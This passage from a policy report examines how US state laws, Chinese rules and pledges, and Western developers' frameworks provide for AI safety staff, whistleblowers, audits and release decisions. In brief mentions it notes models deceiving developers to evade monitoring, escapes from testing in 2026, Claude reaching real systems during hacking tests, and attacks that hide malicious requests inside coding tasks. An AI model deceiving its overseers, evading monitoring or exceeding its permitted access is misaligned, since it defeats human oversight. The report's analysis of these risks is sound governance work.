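The office could narrow this difference. It decides what information the disclosure statement must contain, and it can make rules on further reporting that would help safety and transparency. Those powers seem to allow it to ask who is responsible for carrying out the framework and to whom that person reports. Asking would not restore the duty to have such a person, but a company would find it awkward not to name one.

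### Whistleblower protection for safety staff

California's SB 53 protects safety teams where they exist but does not require companies to have one. It mentions safety staff directly only in its whistleblower section, which defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a catastrophe involving a model, a loss of control that injures someone, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

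A frontier developer may not silence covered employees or retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act, including a failure to follow the framework, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong.

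SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see the reports and responses every quarter, except any report in which they are accused. A tester can therefore reach the board without going through the head of research. This is the closest the law comes to giving safety staff authority, although directors do not have to act on the reports.

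An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons even without the report. A court can issue a temporary order while the case continues and can award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins.

Corvane's 30 testers clearly qualify. An engineer who maintains the training cluster and sees an alarming result probably does not. An outside contractor who tests models does not either, because the definition covers only employees. SB 1047 would have protected both. The engineer can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. That law also covers reports that a developer has broken SB 53.

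Legal protection also depends on what a complaint is about. A tester who reports that Corvane released a model without the approval its framework required has evidence of a violation. The law protects a report that the team has too little computing power to test models properly only if the shortage breaches the framework or creates a specific and substantial danger. Complaints about resources are therefore riskier, but few outsiders would learn of a shortage without them.

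The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee and most of its whistleblower protections. It also lets these employees use the attorney general's existing hotline for workplace complaints.

### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. California and New York had both dropped audit requirements from their bills. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes for the Illinois bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Most of the law applies from January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

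Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), an auditor checks each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor's report must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The phrase matches wording in SB 1047 and the first draft of the RAISE Act, but those bills had another clause requiring the company to designate such people. SB 315 has no such clause, so the auditor may have to assess a role that the company never created.

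This still puts pressure on a company. If Corvane has nobody in charge of its framework, the auditor should record that, and Corvane must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. If it has a risk officer whom the chief executive routinely ignores, the word "empowerment" allows the auditor to report that too. Corvane may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but it would struggle to justify redacting a finding that its risk officer cannot delay a release.

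The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor unredacted access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require that they be read on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives a firm that wants to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

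The state can fine a developer for failing to have an audit or for not following its framework, but an auditor's finding that senior staff have too little power carries no automatic penalty. The act does not define "empowerment", so the rigour of an audit will depend largely on how the auditor interprets the term. An auditor could interview the testers and trace what happened to the last few objections, or could only read the risk officer's job description.

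### Who can enforce the laws

California's law is the only one of the three in force in 2026. Only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties under it, so members of the public can complain about a developer that ignores its own framework but cannot sue for penalties. New York and Illinois likewise leave the main penalties to their attorneys general.

Outsiders will see little of the evidence. Incident reports, risk assessments of internal use and reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the state's emergency services office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce one of the whistleblower reports. Both summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may show how many safety employees made reports but will not identify a company that overruled its risk officer.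 New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

The duty to report incidents also has a high threshold. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The escapes from testing at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 would probably not meet that threshold, though a case involving deception might qualify under another category. A breach of the framework does not require injury, so it is the more promising basis for a case about safety roles, provided that the framework contains a definite commitment.

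A single $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large", whereas the EU can impose fines of up to 3% of turnover. Penalties for repeated violations could add up, and a lawsuit would embarrass a company that advertises its caution. But if a developer considered only the fine, paying it would often cost less than delaying a release.

Federal law could also displace the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the Trump administration wants comprehensive federal legislation to replace differing state laws. All three states already allow a developer to meet some duties by following equivalent federal rules, but Illinois accepts such rules only if they also require independent audits.

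### Flexible disclosure or a named role

One argument for flexible disclosure is that little is known about which structures work. Newsom wrote in his veto message that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", and a statute that prescribes a company's internal structure is hard to update. Flexibility also lets a company keep a structure that already works, as it does under the EU's code. A law that required one structure would push some companies to create a post they did not need.

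Disclosure also produces evidence. Before SB 53, the largest developers had published frameworks voluntarily, but California's legislators found that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover ten subjects, so outsiders can compare companies and see which arrangements last. DLA Piper notes that information published under one state's law is available everywhere and could support stricter rules later. A state that started by requiring companies to appoint an officer would learn less about the alternatives.

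Supporters of a named role can reply that disclosure works only if someone inside the company makes sure the document is true. A framework may run to dozens of pages, with duties spread over research, security and legal staff, and one senior person would answer for all of it. The requirement would cost little for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the company could still set up any committee or team it likes.

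Under the current rules, a developer that promises a powerful risk officer takes on a legal risk that a less specific competitor avoids. Requiring every large developer to designate someone for the role would also remove the advantage of being vague, because all of them would have to meet the same minimum. The requirement would not give that person any power, and legislators can easily require only the title, as the December version of the RAISE Act did.

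Supporters of Illinois's SB 315 emphasize verification more than the safety post itself. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said that the bill "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". For safety roles, verification is probably the better priority if a state can have only one of the two. An auditor who honestly assesses "empowerment" can find both that a post is vacant and that its holder lacks power, while a duty to designate someone reveals only a vacancy. California's SB 1047 included both requirements in 2024. With a single clause, Illinois could also require companies to appoint the senior personnel whom auditors will assess.

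## Safety teams and ethics committees at Chinese AI companies

China asks AI companies for more internal structure than California, New York or Illinois does. It has long required mines and many factories to have safety departments. Since 2022, three instruments have called on AI companies to have specialist staff, an ethics committee, and a safety leader with a team. The ethics committee can stop a project before it starts, a power that neither the EU's code nor the American laws give to anyone inside a company. Outsiders still know little about how many of these bodies exist or how they work.

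| Instrument | What companies should have | Legal force | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation rules, in force since March 2022 | Specialised staff suited to the scale of the service | Binding rules from four agencies | Warning and order to correct, then suspension of updates and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan |
| AI ethics review measures, April 2026 | An ethics committee, or reviews by an outside centre | Government measures from ten bodies, in force on a trial basis | None of their own, but other laws apply |
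| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | A safety leader and specialised teams | Voluntary pledge to an industry alliance that a ministry guides | None |

### Staff for algorithm security

China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) apply to companies that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate content for users in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them jointly with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator.

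Article 7 makes each company primarily responsible for the security of its algorithms. The company must set up management systems for tasks including ethics review, content checks, data protection, fraud prevention and emergency response. It must also provide specialised staff and technical support suited to the scale of its service. The rules do not specify how many staff are needed or whom they report to.

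Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file details with the regulator within ten working days of launch. Article 24 lists the provider's name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and several other items, but not the name of a person responsible for algorithm security. The list is open-ended, so the online filing form may require one, but the rules would still not give that person any duties or powers. Officials must accept a complete filing within 30 working days, which leaves little time to check whether the staff behind the self-assessment are competent.

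The maximum fine is 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), which a developer in New York would owe after two weeks of failing to file its disclosure statement. Suspension is a greater threat, because a news or video app that cannot publish anything new soon loses its users. Regulators can impose a suspension only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

### Ethics committees that can reject a project

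In early April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other government bodies issued measures on the ethics review of AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an English translation. The measures apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies engaged in AI work must set up an ethics committee. The provision imposing this duty cites Article 4 of China's 2023 general rules on science ethics, so those rules also help determine whom it covers.

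The draft measures required a committee only "where conditions permit". The ministry removed those words from the final version, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China. The measures are still less firm about having a committee than about getting projects reviewed, because a company without a committee can send its projects to an outside service centre, which local authorities or government departments may set up.

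A committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members from these different backgrounds must attend a full review meeting. The committee can invite outside advisers, but they have no vote. The company must provide staff, offices and funding, and take effective steps to let the committee work independently. As in the EU's code, there is no minimum for staff, offices or funding.

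The project leader applies to the committee with a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a project plan covering the algorithms, data sources, funding, tests and expected users. The committee assesses the project on human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. It has 30 days, or longer in complex cases, to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It normally reviews approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them.

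If Corvane, the hypothetical developer, were based in Shanghai, its head of research would need the committee's approval before starting work on the new coding model. The committee could refuse because the plan did not explain what Corvane would do if the model became good at finding exploitable software flaws. The head of research could appeal within three working days, but to the same committee, and the measures give the chief executive no right to overrule it. On paper, the committee would be in a much stronger position than Corvane's risk officer was in Europe.

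Corvane discovered the model's hacking ability in tests shortly before release, long after a committee would have approved the project. The project leader has to report changes in risk, and the committee could then suspend the work. But the project leader is the head of research, who wanted to go ahead with the release. If nobody else told the committee, it might not learn of the problem until its next annual review.

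Committees can also use a simplified procedure, in which two members review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. If either member objects or has doubts, the project goes to a full meeting. This is sensible for minor projects, since a large developer may start hundreds of them a year. But because the committee itself decides which projects are low-risk, it can also use the procedure to avoid conflict.

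Outside experts review the committee's decision for three kinds of project:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where there are risks to safety or health

After the committee passes such a project, the company applies to a local authority or, if it is a centrally owned enterprise, to the relevant government department. The authority forms an expert group, which checks whether the committee's opinion is reasonable and complies with the rules, and replies within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion and reviews the project at least every six months.

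A project can skip the outside expert review if it already falls under the registration, filing or approval rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI services, and those rules include ethical requirements. Public chatbots in China normally need such a registration, so the experts may see fewer of the leading models than the list suggests. For exempt projects, the company's own committee would be the only body to carry out an ethics review under the measures.

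The measures contain no fines of their own and refer instead to other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Companies may worry more about a delayed launch. Geopolitechs reports that they must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, so skipping the review could make it hard to bring a product to market. Companies therefore have a strong reason to get approval, but not necessarily to make the review rigorous.

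Organisations must register their committees on a national platform and submit annual reports on the committees' work. There appears to be no public count of the committees at AI companies or of the projects they have rejected. Much of the practical detail was still missing when the measures came out. Concordia AI reported that two state-affiliated institutes planned standards on how committees should work and what skills reviewers need.

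### A pledge with a ministry behind it

One of those institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), also drafted the voluntary pledge. CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry, and it issued the pledge, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), through the China AI Industry Alliance, which the ministry guides. In the first of the pledge's six promises, signatories agree to name a leader responsible for AI safety and security and to set up specialised teams for risk assessment and safety governance. They also promise to test models before releasing or updating them, with the help of experts who try to break the safeguards.

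Seventeen companies signed in December 2024, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Five more had joined by July 2025, among them the phone makers Honor and Vivo. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, was not among the 22.

The companies' first promise is to have a standing safety team, which neither binding instrument clearly requires. The companies do not say how senior the team's leader should be, how many people it needs or whether anyone can delay a release.

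No court can enforce the pledge, but *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) argues that the ministry's backing gives it particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. It also notes that in 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance produced recommendations and a joint pledge that became the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 could reasonably expect some of its promises to become law.

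### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An *anquan* team may protect servers from hackers, remove banned political content, or study whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, posted an updated version of the pledge in Chinese and English. The Chinese title uses *anquan* once, which the English title translates as "Security and Safety".

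*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Graylin's contacts close to Chinese regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and information control. Developers largely did not prioritise the risk of losing control of an AI system, although some safety institutes were paying more attention to it.

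The technical standards have the same emphasis. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites research showing that standards for generative AI treat departures from the Communist Party's approved narratives as a content security risk. When the group asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 model to evaluate Xi Jinping or explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the model avoided answering. Moonshot was not among the pledge's first 22 signatories, so binding content rules are a more likely explanation than any voluntary commitment.

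A company could therefore fill the required posts, fund the team well and give it real authority, yet do little about catastrophic risks. This would be a failure at the last of the five stages. The team's work may still help somewhat. Good cybersecurity makes it harder to steal a model, and a filter built to catch political content can also block instructions for making a weapon. But staff who mainly check a chatbot's answers might not notice that a model had learned to deceive the people testing it.

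The meaning of *anquan* is also broadening. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that CAICT has expanded its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, the severe dangers of the most capable models. If CAICT's tests start to cover these risks, companies that want good results will need staff who understand them.

### What companies have disclosed

CAICT began asking companies in March 2025 how they were carrying out the pledge. In July, 18 of them disclosed 43 practices on a public website. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a research report on AI safety governance, the practices covered the organisation of safety teams, risk management, methods for attacking their own models and emergency response.

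The disclosures are weak evidence about any particular team. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) called them "relatively generic" and found no detailed information on individual companies. The disclosures suggest that some signatories have a structure they are willing to describe, but they do not reveal its budget or whether it has ever delayed a model. CAICT itself treats verifying the disclosures as future work, which the industry could do through testing and cooperation with third parties.

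CAICT's report describes a problem of authority in large companies. It says that AI safety usually belongs to one business department, although managing AI also involves IT, research, legal and compliance staff. The passage's heading translates roughly as "small departments struggle to move large groups". Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all helped with the report, and CAICT promotes the pledge, so neither the companies nor CAICT had an obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. However, the passage gives no figures and names no companies.

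Elsewhere, the report recommends that companies set up specialist governance bodies. It names the committee and office that Microsoft created and lists the kinds of experts who work in IBM's. A single sentence on Chinese companies says that Tencent, Alibaba and others have also set up such bodies.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The companies may have internal policies, so this is evidence of secrecy more than of inaction. But all three are covered by the pledge, in which signatories promise to proactively disclose their safety governance measures. Without published frameworks, outsiders lack the specific commitments that they can use in California to judge a company's conduct.

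Z.ai provided the only staffing figure, 20 to 30 full-time technical staff in three teams responsible for evaluation, safety and post-training. It preferred not to disclose the teams' missions. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training, so some of these staff probably worked on making the model more useful as well as safer. The figure shows that Z.ai filled and funded these posts, but it does not show whether the teams were independent of the staff who build the models.

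Z.ai also had a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. The institute found no equivalent written requirement at OpenAI. A Chinese developer may therefore be more open with its government than with the public, and outsiders who rely on published documents will tend to underestimate its safety work.

Some American companies are also secretive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put xAI and Meta in the same tier as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, all with major gaps in their risk disclosure, safety frameworks and governance.

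Investors may get better information than the public has had so far. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* described Z.ai and MiniMax's stock market listing documents as a new source on how Chinese developers present AI safety. A company has to be more careful about what it tells investors than what it posts on a pledge website, because investors can sue over false statements.

### Testing before release

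Companies must complete a security assessment and a filing before launching a public generative AI service in China. This requirement creates steady work for *anquan* staff but does not guarantee that anyone looks for dangerous capabilities. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute. According to that summary, Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require developers to regularly attack their own models and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

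Some developers also use outside tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Z.ai told the institute it had worked with CAICT on evaluations of "general safety issues", a description vague enough to cover anything from offensive language to help with biological weapons.

CAICT's most detailed published results concern models that write code. Its test set contains more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages and uses 13 attack methods, such as hiding a malicious request inside an ordinary programming task. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek.

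| Rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT anonymised most of its results, so readers generally cannot match a rating to a company. However, at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been rated medium or high risk, the two worst categories, because eleven models received those ratings and Zhipu and DeepSeek had only six models between them.

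All three companies had signed the pledge seven months earlier. Their ratings show that signing did not by itself produce safe coding models, but the ratings are poor evidence on whether safety teams help. CAICT tested only the models, so a high-risk rating could mean that a company had no safety team, that managers overruled a good one, or that the team had concentrated on content. The ratings also lack a comparison with companies that had not signed or with the same companies' earlier models.

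Much of the work concerns content. In another test, for example, CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company, examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before answering. About 6% of the reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which the testers called a new type of content security risk.

CAICT's 2026 tests, scheduled for June and July, were open to companies that registered, and participants could earn certificates. The companies that volunteer are likely to be those that expect to do well. A poor result also has limited consequences. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), the bodies that know most about testing models in both China and the United States often lack regulatory authority, while the bodies with that authority lack the expertise. CAICT can tell the industry ministry that a model is dangerous,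 but someone else would decide whether to act.

### Real capacity or formal structures

The main argument that China is building real capacity is that the state has persisted. Public disclosures, model tests and a compulsory ethics review system followed the pledge within 16 months. The ministry made the committee duty stricter between the draft and the final version, even as other Chinese AI rules became softer during drafting. Officials can also influence companies in ways these texts don't mention. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups.

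Companies seem to be responding. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model. A staged release can give a safety team time to find problems before everyone has access. The pledge or the ethics measures may not have caused these changes, since competition, foreign customers or worry about the models themselves could also have led to them.

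Sceptics can point out that little has been verified. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) treats the companies' compliance with the pledge as not yet demonstrated. It adds that no Chinese signatory of the earlier Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it calls compliance patchy worldwide. Graylin found in 2026 that Chinese developers generally treated safety as an obligation to the government rather than a research priority. A safety team that works mainly to meet government requirements has little reason to look for dangers that officials have not asked about.

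Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American restrictions on advanced chips leave Chinese developers with less computing power for safety tests. The contacts have an interest in saying so because they want the restrictions lifted, but the claim is plausible, since safety tests compete with training for the same chips. None of the three Chinese instruments reserves computing power for safety staff.

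Both views may be right about different risks. Chinese companies follow the content rules closely and find existing requirements burdensome, which suggests that state pressure changes what they do when officials know what they want and can check the result. On catastrophic risks, officials have asked for less and can check very little, so symbolic compliance is much easier. The ethics committees could change this, because they have the power to reject a project. The annual reports they must submit could show whether any committee has used this power, and publishing the number of rejections would be more informative than another list of good practices.

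## Safety roles that AI developers actually have

Outsiders know more about safety roles at Western AI developers than at Chinese ones, because most leading Western companies have published safety frameworks. These describe very different arrangements. Anthropic has a named officer, OpenAI has a board committee, and Google DeepMind refers to governance bodies without naming them. The frameworks contain much less about budgets and real authority. Former employees have provided some information about both, and a few companies have recently let outside evaluators see internal material.

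### What the published frameworks promise

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, produced the most detailed comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the 12 companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit on 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the practice, and 50% if it describes the practice in reasonable detail but leaves important gaps. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

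The median company scored 18% overall and 20% on governance. Anthropic had the highest governance score, 49%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. The gap between the median and this best-of-peers score was larger for governance than for any other part of risk management. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy mature governance practices from banking or aviation but have not, whereas the methods for risk analysis may not exist yet.

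| Company | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Median of all 12 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |

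Eight of the 12 companies scored 0% for an executive risk officer, and seven scored 0% for internal audit. Microsoft did best on audit because its framework falls under the company's general internal audit, though the auditors may check only whether staff followed procedure. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, described a strong board committee. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, was the only company with a management committee devoted to AI risk. Most of the structures in the EU's four responsibilities therefore existed somewhere in the industry, but no company had all of them.

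Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. Most have written down a decision procedure but have not given anyone independent a firm role in it.

These scores are based on documents rather than conduct, so a company with good internal practices will score badly if its framework is short, and one with a detailed framework will score well even if it ignores it. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Companies also score points for promising a process, whether or not the process is good. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall, so that result warrants some caution.

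The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions. The third version replaced them with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and its score for advice and challenge fell. No change in practice is known, and the councils may still meet as before, but outsiders no longer have a named body to ask about.

The ranking also depends on what assessors count. Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because its framework contains more explicit promises to model threats and monitor released models. AI Lab Watch, which considers a broader range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

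### Who can stop a release

SaferAI scored frameworks from 2025 or earlier. To our knowledge, only Anthropic has changed the roles since, in a replacement framework. The table combines the scored frameworks with Anthropic's replacement.

| Company | Main safety roles | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer; Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board | Senior executives, the board and the trust each have a point at which they can object to major advances |
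| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group; Safety and Security Committee of the board | The advisory group recommends, executives decide, and the board can reverse the decision |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer; internal audit | Designated senior executives decide; the officer's own powers are unclear |
| Meta | A leadership team, with outside experts where relevant | The leadership team decides; no separate challenger |
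| Google DeepMind | Unnamed governance bodies | Unclear |
| xAI | No dedicated risk officer | Unclear; the company "may" shut a system down |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had the broadest powers of any individual in the study. Under the 2025 policy, the officer approved training and release decisions together with the chief executive and had to ensure safety work had enough resources. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer, or to a director if the report concerned the officer.

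Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its founders, took the post in October 2024 from another founder, Sam McCandlish. In a November 2026 statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said he led much of the company's safety work. A founder is harder to overrule than a compliance manager but also has a large personal stake in the company's success, and a chief science officer has ties to the research that creates the risk. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make risk decisions or to challenge the people who made them.

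Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), identifies veto points for the "CSO" (probably the chief science officer), the chief executive, the board and the trust. No other developer in the table gives a say to as many people or bodies. Mowshowitz still called the document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anyone who wants to block a model now has fewer fixed rules to cite.

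Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another post by thezvi, Amodei said the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He believes Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its lead because of the delay. The delay is good evidence that the company can hold back a valuable model, but weaker evidence of the safety roles' influence, since Amodei may have wanted the delay anyway.

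At OpenAI, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and recommends what to do. Executives can accept the remaining risk against the group's advice, or decide without consulting it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse executives' decisions.

Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later made the committee part of their agreements with OpenAI over its corporate restructuring. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the committee could halt a release. This power puts OpenAI closer than its American rivals to having a mandated safety function with a veto. Kolter would not tell the agency whether the committee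 had ever used it. The committee can act only on problems it knows about, and a weak advisory group would leave it poorly informed.

The other four companies give outsiders less information. Microsoft offers staff an anonymous way to report concerns and reviews its framework every six months, but does not clearly define what its Chief Responsible AI Officer does. Meta firmly commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the commitment might not apply if a rival's model were already as dangerous. xAI weakened several promises between the February and August 2025 versions of its framework, mostly by replacing "would" with "may".

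### OpenAI's Superalignment team

A safety team can have a title and a reporting line and still lack the means to do its work, as OpenAI's Superalignment team showed. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

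No law required the team or the pledge, but the pledge specified an amount of computing power, which the European, American and Chinese rules do not. Even so, this public promise did not guarantee the team those resources.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never met the pledge and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Leike had said publicly a few days earlier that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. OpenAI did not publish figures that would show whether it had met the pledge.

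The wording left room for disagreement. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and reserved 20 of them for the team. Gomez and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year in the computing power used to train frontier models. If OpenAI's total capacity grew fourfold in a year, the company could keep its promise while the team's share fell from 20% to 5%. A mandate that fixed an amount would have the same weakness, while one that fixed a share would need to define what counts as safety work.

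Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups, and John Schulman, another founder, took charge of its alignment research. Later in May, the board set up the Safety and Security Committee, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Schulman left for Anthropic in August, and Altman left the committee in September.

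The committee reviews other people's work, for which it needs information, so it did not replace the team's own research, which needed chips. A company that swaps such a team for a committee may score better on governance but have less capacity to discover how to make its models safe. Spreading safety researchers across product and research teams can put them closer to decisions, but outsiders cannot then easily tell how many resources they receive.

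Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week that spring. It also cites an insider's complaint that staff planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. GPT-4o came out the same week that Sutskever and Leike left.

Similar complaints continued after OpenAI had its committee and advisory group. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to thezvi's post *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that they had to change their culture, beyond particular rules or laws. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week. The post says the company felt forced to do so, and the firings alone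 do not show that it was punishing dissent. Robinson's account is more useful because his job was to describe the company's safety work to the public.

### The case for internal audit

An internal auditor could have asked OpenAI's managers how much computing power the Superalignment team had requested and how much it had received, then reported the answer to the board. This would have required access to records and to the directors, but little knowledge of alignment research. The most persuasive argument for internal audit at AI developers is that some of the most serious failures are ordinary ones that a competent person outside the team could find.

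Schuett recommends a permanent function, which differs from "internal audit" in the loose sense of any check that a company runs on itself, such as a research team testing its own model. Safety testing at the large developers is still mostly of the loose kind, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026.

External checks are narrow. Gomez and colleagues found that developers mostly hire outsiders to test particular capabilities or certify their security, and saw little evidence that anyone examined company-wide governance or compliance with the safety frameworks. The checks they listed include Irregular's tests of hacking ability. During such tests in 2026, a mistake let Claude reach real systems. An audit of the test environment, rather than of the model, might have caught it.

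Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance, and they link audits of computer systems to better information security. This does not prove that auditors caused the improvements, because well-managed companies may be more likely to hire good auditors. The studies also cover problems that companies can count, and nobody has comparable evidence for catastrophic AI risk.

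Audits would slow a developer down because they take up the time of engineers and safety researchers, who are already scarce before a launch. In Gomez and colleagues' comparison, auditing a model can directly delay its release, while auditing governance mainly adds procedures and reports. A developer could therefore check every few months whether its safety staff can reach the board, and reserve the more disruptive model audits for its most dangerous models. A company that has promised to delay unsafe releases should accept some friction.

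Capture by management is a harder problem, because auditors who formally report to the board still depend on executives for information and often for their careers. The risk is greater in a young company whose founders dominate both management and the board. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The specialists have less to fear from the chief executive, and the internal head can see material that the company would not give to outsiders. However, if executives choose the specialists, they can avoid the strict ones.

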